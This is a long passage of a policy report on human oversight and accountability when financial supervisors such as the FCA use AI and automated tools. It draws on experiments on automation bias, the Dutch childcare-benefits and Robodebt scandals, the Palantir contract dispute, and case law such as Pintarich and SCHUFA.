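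The officers did better when their written comments included information that is hard to put into a database, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help. They did worse with complicated applications, at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. They also did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation than targets and connections did, and nearly four times as much as the additional information. A supervisor may know much about a bank that the software does not, but that knowledge is less useful at the end of a long day of reviewing alerts.

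### Showing people less, or showing them why

Simplifying what the machine shows can improve decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output and some saw a numerical score. The others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

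The yes-or-no signal at 50% worked best. People who received it were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and six points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than people with the full score.

Removing information from an AI's advice can help by making a loan officer depart from it less often. Suppose an applicant has a score of 55%, and the best decision is to approve the loan. A cautious officer who sees "55%" might refuse it. If the officer sees only "above 50%", the applicant looks the same as one with a score of 90%, so the officer is more likely to approve.

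That is an improvement only if the AI is usually right and the officer has no useful information that the AI lacks. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their experiment so that both conditions held. A supervisor who has dealt with a bank for ten years may know why its figures look strange, and a signal that discourages disagreement would waste that knowledge. Staff might also resist such a signal, as SEC enforcement staff resisted bare "high risk" labels. The 50% threshold was right for loan decisions, but an authority that used it for insider-trading alerts might find that hardly any alerts reached the threshold.

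The opposite approach is to show people the algorithm's reasons. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which only some loan evaluators could see the factors behind an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm was already very accurate. Evaluators who saw its reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. They noticed when the highlighted factors seemed to contradict each other, and their corrections reduced rejections of good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

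Lu calls this "structured disagreement". It differs from general scepticism because disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The interview gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is better evidence that selective disagreement can help than of how much it helps.

### When explanations hide errors

FCA research shows how explanations can backfire. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five invented credit card applications and challenge any decision they thought was wrong. Two decisions were right. In another, the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant. In the other two, it did not take into account the applicant's high income, in one case because it relied entirely on a past debt collection account.

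Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest, which the researchers used as the baseline, listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm used and how important each was. The third added the sources and averages to those factors, and the fourth, the most detailed, also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows how the other three explanations changed the results relative to the baseline, in percentage points.

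| Result | Baseline: all available data | Factors used | Combined version | Combined version with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted failure to consider a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

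People who knew more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged its decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its logic, when they needed to ask whether the logic made sense. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) includes a rule that accepts anyone with no recent debt collection accounts and no late payments. Checking whether an applicant meets that rule takes a few seconds, but recognising that income should count too takes much more thought.

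The experiment did not test this mechanism directly. The right answers also came from a simplified model of who would miss a payment, so a participant who rejected a rich applicant with a history of debt might have had a reasonable view of lending. Still, adding the decision rule made people worse at spotting all three errors when everything else in the explanation was the same.

The messages also stated that the tool did not make decisions on its own. Only 46% of the people given the baseline explanation correctly answered that the algorithm flagged high-risk applicants for manual review, compared with about 34% of those who saw the rule. Explaining how software reaches a result can apparently make an alert look more like a decision.

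These findings can be reconciled with Lu's, whose evaluators used the reasons to find contradictions. In the FCA experiment, two of the explanations also helped slightly with the error that people could find by comparing two pieces of information. They did harm when the information was consistent but the algorithm had left out something important. In the takeover case, an explanation such as "first purchase of this share, four days before the bid" would help an analyst notice that the man had owned the shares before, but it would not prompt the analyst to look for a newspaper article.

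Vaccaro and colleagues found that, averaged over many experiments, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. This average could hide explanations that reduce one kind of error and increase another.

Recognising that an algorithm is flawed may not be enough to stop people from following its poor advice. ZEW reports an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people identify a biased algorithm. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation and used the algorithm for several rounds.

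### Warnings, training and accountability

An on-screen warning is the cheapest remedy and is easy for authorities to add. In the FCA experiment, every participant knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, yet about half of those with the best explanation for the hardest case accepted a wrong decision. Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals more specifically that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as often as the fair AI. Neither experiment had a comparable group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little, but they clearly did not solve the problem.

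Training also has a weak record. Dreyfuss and Hoong review earlier research on teaching people to avoid errors of judgement and conclude that most of it found little effect unless the training was very extensive, such as a course in statistics. Any benefits were usually limited to the subject people had practised. A one-hour online module on automation bias is therefore unlikely to change how supervisors read alerts. Practice on real supervisory files, including some where the software was wrong, is more likely to help because it matches their work.

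In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong, less experienced loan specialists did worse without AI but gained more from it, while experienced ones were less willing to take its advice. Taking the advice was usually right here, but with a tool that made more mistakes, the experienced specialists' reluctance might have helped them.

Accountability pressure means people expect to have to justify their decisions to somebody else. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which this pressure reduced automation bias, but the effect probably depends on what people have to justify. An analyst who fears blame only for ignoring a true alert is under pressure to follow the software.

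In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly judging loan officers on the default rate of the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months, as well as on the number of loans. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of information about borrowers, and that personal connections and the Friday rush harmed their decisions less. But complexity and fatigue harmed their decisions more than before, perhaps because the new policy required more thought. Holding people responsible for quality seems to improve their motives without giving them more time or energy.

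Keeping a person in the process can also make other people trust the result more. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank whose advisers had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The advisers changed the kind of advice given, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers were still more likely to follow this advice than advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments.

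Customers trusted the advice just as much when its label mentioned only the banker, so they do not seem to have believed that combining the human and the AI improved the advice. A further online experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the person. The customers in the study benefited because the advice was good. A manager at a supervisory authority may feel similarly reassured on reading that an analyst has approved an AI's recommendation, even if the analyst has added nothing to it.

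### How well loan officers stand in for supervisors

Loan officers are reasonably comparable to financial supervisors in some ways. They work through many cases, receive recommendations from software, have information the software lacks, and have managers who count their output. Fatigue and targets affect their decisions, and probably affect supervisors' decisions in the same way.

A lender finds out fairly soon whether a borrower repays, at least for the loans it makes. A supervisor who closes an alert may never learn whether the alert was right, so has less chance to learn which recommendations to distrust. The AI in the lending studies was also usually right, while most alerts about rare misconduct are false. A loan officer's tendency to override a good model is therefore weak evidence of whether an analyst will wrongly accept a bad alert.

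Supervisors also know the firms they oversee much better than a loan officer knows an applicant after 30 minutes. This should help them recognise a mistaken alert, but it could also make them too lenient towards people they have worked with for years. The lending results support both possibilities.

Consumers are a weaker substitute for supervisors. The participants in the FCA experiment spent only a short time on invented applications and had no professional knowledge of credit. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and a supervisor would soon stop using a summarising tool that made mistakes at that rate. The experiment gives authorities a good reason to test their explanations on their own staff, but the 20-point fall is not an estimate of how supervisors would perform.

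No published experiment appears to have tested how financial supervisors respond to correct and incorrect alerts. The Dutch study used civil servants, but they were judging teachers. The Federal Reserve trial by Botti and colleagues took place inside a supervisory authority, but it tested how three analysts looked up facts. To measure whether supervisors would accept a wrong alert, an authority would have to give its own staff some alerts it knew to be wrong, without telling them which ones.

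## Who answers for a supervisory decision made with AI

Suppose the FCA drops the takeover case after two years. The man had bought the shares because of the rumour in Wednesday's newspaper, and had called his sister-in-law about a family birthday. He wants to know why the regulator investigated him. The analyst can tell him that the summary in the file looked convincing, but the AI agent that wrote it had left out the newspaper article. A manager had approved the referral on the analyst's advice, and a data scientist had set the threshold that put the man on the list. Each of these people can describe one step, but none of them made the whole decision to investigate him.

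Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. In an earlier chapter, Bovens (2005) says the process starts when the actor gives the forum information about its performance, results or procedures, often having to add reasons if something has gone wrong. Debate and judgement follow, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that this mostly happens after the event.

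Being accountable for a mistake is different from having caused it. The agent was one cause of the man's ordeal, but software has no duty to explain itself and nothing to lose. Blame is a judgement that somebody behaved badly. The head of enforcement might have to account to MPs for an investigation whose file they never opened, but might avoid blame by persuading the MPs that the procedures were sound. Legal liability means the law makes somebody pay compensation or punishes them, and a regulator can be accountable for a decision without being liable for it.

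### The bodies that can demand an explanation

The FCA answers to several forums, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Forum | What it can examine | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Tribunal | A penalty or ban that the accused contests | Hear the evidence afresh and reach a different result |
| Courts | Whether the FCA acted within the law | Cancel a decision |
| Parliament | Almost anything, through bodies such as the Treasury Committee | Question executives in public, criticise them and change the law |
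| National Audit Office | The FCA's accounts and how well it spends its money | Report to Parliament |
| Complaints Commissioner | Complaints about how the FCA acted or failed to act | Recommend an apology or a payment, which the FCA can refuse |
| The public and the press | What the FCA publishes and what others reveal | Damage its reputation |

The tribunal has some of the strongest powers, but it cannot help the man because the FCA dropped the case before imposing a penalty. He could complain to the FCA and then to the Complaints Commissioner, though without knowing that an alert had started the case.

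He probably cannot sue for negligence either. Parliament has protected the FCA and its staff from claims for damages over their regulatory work, unless they acted in bad faith or breached somebody's human rights. Many countries have similar protection, and the Basel Committee's principles for banking supervision call for it. The protection is sensible because a supervisor that expects a lawsuit from every bank it restrains might hesitate to restrain any. But besides compensating the man, a negligence trial would let his lawyers demand documents showing how the alert arose and who checked it. Without such trials, the other forums have to obtain that information.

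Parliaments can question a supervisor's methods only if they know what to ask. At a Treasury Committee session on 24 March 2026, an MP asked the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, whether a recent change in how the FCA measures insider trading meant the old method was wrong. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Rathi answered that the method had improved and that the FCA had published the changes. The MP could question this technical choice because the FCA had made it public. Few authorities publish anything comparable about their use of AI.

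### How the explanation gets lost

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Madalina Busuioc argues that algorithms can weaken every stage of the relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to. The forum lacks information about how the system works, and the officials who use it may know little more. Officials cannot justify a result they do not understand, and the forum cannot choose a suitable remedy if nobody can find the fault. Design choices such as the alert threshold are also policy choices, so an authority that buys software may be adopting policy set by somebody else. Busuioc therefore favours models that people can interpret when the stakes are high.

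An interpretable model helps a tribunal or a committee of MPs more reliably than it helps a reviewer. In the FCA's credit experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule became worse at noticing what it had left out. A tribunal or committee would still need to see the rule to ask whether it was reasonable. Resch reports that in the State of SupTech survey, 18% of authorities named the difficulty of explaining AI outputs as a major barrier, while only 8.1% named algorithmic bias. Resch suspects that authorities without bias audits underreport the risk because they cannot see it.

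Even with a perfectly clear model, responsibility can be spread over so many people that nobody takes it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It can affect how carefully people work as well as who answers afterwards. For example, an analyst with sole charge of a case might open the original trading records 90% of the time. If four people share the case and all sign the file, each may open the records only 40% of the time, trusting the others to look. The chance that nobody looks is then 0.6⁴, or 13%, compared with 10% for the single analyst.

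Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold every member of a group responsible, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Starting at the top is simple for outsiders, who do not need to understand the internal workflow. Judging individuals is fairer, but someone must reconstruct who did what, and the blame can stop at the most visible person.

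When an automated system fails, the most visible person is often the one who was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of an operator who had little control. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. They thought a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because a light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

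A supervisor who has nine seconds to approve each letter is in a similar position. If a letter is a mistake, the record will show the supervisor's name but not that management allowed only nine seconds for the check. But an analyst who had the newspaper article, enough time to read it and the authority to close the case should answer for ignoring it.

Suppliers can make an explanation impossible by treating their software as a trade secret. Houston's school district scored its teachers with a private company's secret formula and relied on the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculation. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the procedure was unfair, and the district later settled. A regulator that ranked brokers with a score it could not recalculate would have the same problem when a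 broker asked why it was ranked first.

### Whether a human reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable

Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make accountability worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green's first objection is that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they often miss bad advice and override good advice. His second is that the policies still reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise have seemed too unreliable or controversial. When the tool fails, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

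Green would require the agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency could use the tool only after the public had a chance to review the justification.

Green's policy could accommodate the fact that people sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes, as staff at the US child welfare hotline did, because the hotline would have evidence to submit. Individual cases are a more difficult problem for the policy, since approval in advance covers a tool in general and not one man's purchase. Somebody still has to find the newspaper article, however good the evidence from testing. Institutional review can also become a formality, and an official certificate might reassure the public even more than a human reviewer does.

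A flawed tool should also be compared with the alternative. Without its software, the FCA would choose suspects through tips, hunches and whatever trades its staff happened to notice, and it would probably explain those choices no better. Green argues most convincingly that an authority that defends a tool by pointing to its human reviewers should have to prove that they improve the results. The FCA does part of this already, because its ethics framework requires an independent evaluation of every use of AI before deployment, according to Resch, but the public review Green proposes would go further.

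### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Two failures in benefits administration are useful tests of these arguments because official inquiries established who had known what. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a model trained on earlier applications to give each new one a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had chosen a file, and that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

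The official therefore knew that an applicant was suspicious, but not that nationality might be part of the reason. Somebody who had seen the factors could have objected to them. Without them, the official could only look for something wrong in the file, and small errors were easy to find.

Under the administration's reading of the law, a parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. The administration also refused payment plans to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

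The model was only part of the cause. Many families came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childcare agency and treated all its customers as possible fraudsters. The harsh repayments came from a reading of the law that would have ruined families however officials had selected their files. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, as well as parliament for demanding toughness on fraud and the administrative courts for upholding that reading until 2019. Several forums had therefore been available to the parents for years but had failed them.

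The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, after which Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. The resignation was a heavy political consequence, but individual parents did not learn from it why an official had pulled their files.

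### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt involved no machine learning. Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported.

For example, a student might have earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed support from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings during the claim. Averaged over the year, the student's income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. The government demanded money back unless the student could produce old payslips.

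Before the scheme, officials compared the same two sets of data, but a compliance officer examined mismatches and could ask the employer for the real dates and amounts. From 2016, the scheme removed most of this human review and left recipients to prove the software wrong. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. By the time the scheme collapsed in 2019, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

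The royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated in 2017, departments withheld some of the facts, and the Ombudsman's report did not question the scheme's legality. The appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the department did not appeal. Decisions at that level were not public, so other people with debts usually never learned of them. The government conceded in 2019, when one recipient took her case to the Federal Court.

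Taxpayers have borne most of the cost. The government refunded the debts, paid A$112 million to settle a class action and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct, but those who had left could no longer be dismissed. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, a minister when the scheme was designed and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

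The Dutch case supports Green, since the human check existed and gave little protection. Robodebt fits Green's argument less well, because removing human work did enormous damage. The compliance officers had been useful mainly because they could obtain payslips, and a rule that brought back only their signatures would have changed very little. A supervisor's review likewise depends on access to evidence from outside the system. Financial firms can contest decisions more easily than people on benefits, because they have lawyers and know the rules, but the man in the takeover case has neither advantage.

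### Who should be able to explain what

An authority can limit the problem of many hands by naming a person responsible for each part of the process before anything goes wrong. The division below is one way to do this for a tool like the one in the takeover case.

| Role | What this person or body controls | What they must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Whether the authority uses the model | What the model compares, how staff tested it and which abuses it tends to miss |
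| Data owner | The records that go into the model | Where the records came from, what errors they contain and who is missing from them |
| Threshold setter | The score that triggers an alert | Why they chose it, and how many false alerts and missed cases they expected |
| Alert reviewer | Whether to close an alert or open an inquiry | What they read besides the alert, and which innocent explanations they considered |
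| Case lead | The evidence in the file | How each item supports the case, and what the software set aside |
| Final decision-maker | Whether to investigate or impose a penalty | The reasons for the decision, without relying on the score |
| Board | Which tasks AI may do, and how much staff time goes to checking | Why it accepted the risk, and how it knows that the reviews work |
| Supplier | The design of the software and later changes to it | What the software does and what changed, in enough detail for the authority to explain it to a court |

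The alert reviewer answers for the review but not for the number of alerts in the queue, which the threshold setter and the board control. This protects the analyst from taking the blame for problems they had little control over. In the takeover case, the case lead would have to explain why the newspaper article was missing from the file. The final decision-maker would answer to outsiders for the whole investigation and could not refer the man to the data scientist.

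The table has no row for an AI agent because an agent cannot suffer consequences. If an agent acts within set limits, whoever set the limits must explain its actions. This will become harder as agents do more. Mills warns that accountability is harder to trace when models change and when firms depend on outside model providers and other companies' agents. The review recommends that the FCA update its own accountability framework as it delegates more work to AI. Resch wants authorities to define who is liable when an autonomous agent makes a mistake.

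The supplier is the weakest part of the arrangement because its duties come from a contract with the authority, so it owes no explanation directly to the man or the tribunal. The authority therefore has to secure the right to an explanation before it signs the contract. The FCA's *SREP (Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process) AI POC* (2026), a contract notice from July, is for a trial of AI in the reviews supervisors use to judge whether a firm has enough capital and cash for its risks. If such a review led the FCA to demand more capital, the firm would want to know how the software had affected the figure. A supervisor who could not get an answer from the supplier would have to repeat the work without the software.

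### Whether the FCA's executives meet the standard for firms

The FCA already requires financial firms to name who is responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, a firm needs the regulator's approval to appoint its most senior people. The FCA Handbook explains that each application must include a statement of the parts of the business the person will manage. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

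The FCA applies what it calls the "core principles" of the regime to its own executives and expects them to be accountable for the functions they personally direct. According to the National Law Review, the document that sets this out contains a map of management responsibilities, the names of the people covered and a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager. The public can therefore find out which executive is in charge of enforcement or data. A good test for AI would be whether each important tool appears in a senior manager's statement.

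The FCA's version differs most from the one for firms in its consequences. The Treasury appoints the chief executive and most of the board, but no outside regulator approves the other executives or can fine them for failing to take reasonable steps. The FCA can discipline or dismiss its own staff, as any employer can. In Bovens's terms, the FCA has identified the actors and accepted a duty to explain, but the sanctions they face are much weaker than those the FCA can impose on a banker.

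The collapse of London Capital & Finance tested this arrangement without any AI. The company failed in 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors, many of whom thought their investment was safe. The Treasury ordered an independent investigation by Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, who found in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. Members of the public had phoned with warnings, but staff failed to act on them properly. Gloster held three senior people responsible, including Andrew Bailey, the former head of the FCA, who had since become governor of the Bank of England.

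Gloster told the Treasury Committee that Bailey had asked for the removal of references to the responsibility of individuals. Bailey replied that the aim had been to separate responsibility from personal culpability. He apologised to the investors and remained governor. His distinction is fair, because a chief executive can be accountable for a failure without having behaved badly. But the regime exists largely to stop senior bank managers from escaping scrutiny when mistakes happen several levels below them.

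The standard for firms is changing. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out the government's final package of reforms, following a 2025 consultation on ways to reduce the burden on firms. AI seems to have created little demand for changing the accountability model, since none of the firms that responded to the Mills Review argued for doing so.

### The dispute over Palantir

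The most prominent dispute over a UK regulator's AI supplier concerns the FCA and Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for the NHS and the Ministry of Defence. UK Spending's *Enterprise Search Decision Intelligence PoC* (2026) describes the project as a test of whether a supplier could make it possible to search all the FCA's datasets. The 12-week trial began on 30 January 2026. According to The Stack, the FCA's director of data, technology and information said that it was not "an operational AI system" and did not give Palantir unrestricted access to data.

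At the Treasury Committee's March session, MPs asked what Palantir could see. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's data chief, first said that the company would have access only to records that the FCA put into the trial. When asked which records, she said they included all the information the FCA uses to identify financial crime, such as links between people, firms and addresses. She then said that Palantir would not have access to the underlying intelligence, because only its software would process it. These answers can be consistent if the software reads the records but Palantir's employees do not. An MP had to ask several questions to get these answers, and most people named in the data will never have the chance to question the FCA about it.

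The same MP asked about independent oversight. Rusu cited the FCA's control over the trial's technical design and the contract's data protection terms, and confirmed that the FCA's own supplier management teams did the auditing. Another MP asked whether Palantir could keep any data. Rathi replied that this would break the contract and the law, and that no public body could be 100% certain of a supplier's compliance. The answer was candid, but it concerned liability after a breach, and an outside auditor would be better placed to discover that a breach had occurred.

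Palantir's American ownership also caused disagreement over the US CLOUD Act, which can oblige American technology companies to hand over data to US authorities. Rusu assured the committee that the Act did not apply and that the data would stay in the UK. Martin Wrigley, an MP on another committee, later warned that it might apply, according to Vigilance Security Magazine.

The Star's *Britain's FCA defends Palantir contract award before lawmakers* (2026) reports that John Glen, a Conservative MP, worried about Palantir becoming "ubiquitous across government". Rusu explained that the procurement had been "blind", so the FCA had not known who the winning bidder was, and that it had not discussed Palantir's other public contracts with central government. A blind process protects against favouritism, but it also allows each public body to justify its own purchase without anyone having to justify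 the state's overall dependence on one company, which is the problem of many hands on a larger scale.

Rathi told Glen that excluding Palantir would have meant a lower-quality trial. This is a serious argument, because a regulator with inferior tools will miss more fraud. But a tool's quality at the time of purchase is little guide to how easily the authority could stop using it later. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) reports that in June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". The committee asked for a strategy to end vendor lock-in, in which a customer depends so heavily on a supplier that switching is too expensive or disruptive. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports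 that the government agreed in October to develop one, based on stronger internal capacity and open standards. The Treasury Committee had raised the FCA's relationship with Palantir again that month, according to Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026).

Most of the MPs' questions in March were about who could see the data and where it would be held. If the FCA put a search tool like this into regular use, MPs would also need to ask whether staff could explain its results. An investigator who searched for innocent explanations of the man's purchase would want to know why the newspaper article had not appeared, and the supplier might be the only one able to explain it.

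The FCA may soon have to negotiate for such answers. In May, it published a notice of a possible project, FCA's *Decision Intelligence* (2026). The project's name resembles that of the Palantir trial, but this does not prove that the two are connected. The FCA had not decided how to buy the work and might split it into several contracts below the value at which the full procurement rules apply. Smaller contracts could make it easier to replace a supplier, but only if the FCA can move its data and search settings to the new one. They could also attract less attention from Parliament, and an investigator who needed to know why a document was missing might have to ask several companies.

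## When the law treats a decision as a human one, and how it can be challenged

Even when an authority names an official as the final decision-maker, a court may have to work out whether that official actually made the decision. Judges usually start with who holds the power. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can appoint investigators if it appears to the FCA that circumstances suggest insider dealing, and it can leave that judgement to its staff. In the takeover case, a manager who read the file and found the purchase suspicious would meet this condition. If the manager approved whatever the software put forward, it is doubtful that the circumstances had "appeared" to the FCA to suggest insider dealing.

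Permission to delegate to staff does not necessarily cover software. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, advises officials considering an automated system to ask first whether they have the legal power to decide that way. He sees little difficulty where AI helps a person who is actively deciding. The power to use a system that decides by itself is more doubtful, because legislators often did not have automation in mind when they wrote the statute.

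In Australia, a system that makes an administrative decision under a statute needs express authority in that law, according to *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation. In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of such authority in primary legislation. OPC also wants each law to name a person with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own. This gives the public somebody to hold responsible, but the named person may never have heard of the case.

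The OPC note advises agencies to take legal advice before automating decisions that need judgement. Its examples include whether to begin an investigation and whether somebody is a "fit and proper person", two of the decisions financial supervisors make most often.

### The rule against a closed mind

An official with discretion must not "fetter" it by following a rule so rigidly that the merits of the case no longer matter. English courts let authorities adopt policies if officials will still listen to somebody with something new to say. The FCA could therefore adopt a policy of investigating purchases with a risk score above 90, but it would fetter its discretion if it required the analyst to open an inquiry even after finding Wednesday's newspaper rumour.

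Sales suggests that where the law gives a person discretion, the rule may confine AI to an assisting role, such as raising red flags for somebody to examine. That person should be able to show that they had the authority and competence to change the result and that they considered all the relevant data. Courts should also check whether the person considered how accurate the system is in live use, and any relevant facts that the system does not include, such as the newspaper article.

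English law also requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* points out that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from. A supervisor who relied on a score from a supplier's secret method would have this problem even if the score was correct.

These rules work best against written policies. An analyst may be free to close an alert but fear being blamed if the suspect turns out to be guilty. That fear fetters the analyst's discretion in practice, but a judge who read the FCA's procedures would find nothing wrong with them. The rules can also conflict with fairness between cases, because analysts, unlike software, do not apply the same standard to everyone. Sales accepts that consistency is a benefit and wants courts to take it into account.

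### A letter that nobody had decided to send

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) is the best-known case on whether a computer-generated letter is a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official spoke to him, typed details into a template and had the system send a letter, which the official did not read. According to the letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115 by a certain date, and this "payout figure" included interest.

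Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest. The official explained that he had meant only to allow more time to pay the tax itself, and had not decided about the interest. All three judges thought the letter naturally read as settling the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it, and that although the letter was an outward act, nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed.

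Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly make decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the letter would look like a decision to the outside world. He also doubted the majority's expectation that such mistakes would be rare. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

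*Pintarich* protects people less than its emphasis on human thought suggests. Suppose an agent drafts a letter telling a broker that an inquiry is over, and a supervisor sends it believing that it only acknowledges some documents. On the majority's reasoning, the authority could later reopen the inquiry because nobody had decided to close it. The broker would have relied on the letter with no way of knowing what the supervisor was thinking.

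The same reasoning could help a firm that was ordered to produce documents if no official had considered the order. But the majority asked only whether somebody had reached a conclusion, so a supervisor who spent nine seconds on the order and meant to send it would probably have made a decision. The case does not bind courts outside Australia, and a British court might protect the broker by holding the FCA to a clear promise.

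### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

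The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign the final decision. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency about its data, and it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores. It withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

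The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither organisation would have had to explain the result, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank did not know how the score worked. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on this finding. An authority therefore has to look at what its staff do with its scores, rather than at its organisation chart, to tell whether the scores are decisions.

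Suppose a European supervisor reviews 1,000 proposed bank directors a year. Its software searches court records and news reports and gives 40 candidates a high risk score. Staff refuse 38 of those 40, but only 10 of the other 960. The 95% refusal rate looks like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. One of the 38 could argue that the score had decided her application before an official opened it.

The supervisor could reply that its staff had read the court records the software used and reached the same conclusion. As with automation bias, agreement alone cannot show whether staff judged for themselves, but cases where the software was wrong might. If it had wrongly matched some applicants to convicted people with the same names and staff had approved them anyway, that would show the officials were judging for themselves.

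The gap that worried the court is also smaller when a supervisor builds its own tool, because it can explain the score to the director it refuses. If the supervisor buys scores from a company that keeps its method secret, the situation is much closer to SCHUFA. If the score counts as an automated decision, the supervisor would normally need a law that authorises it. That law would have to let the director state her case, obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

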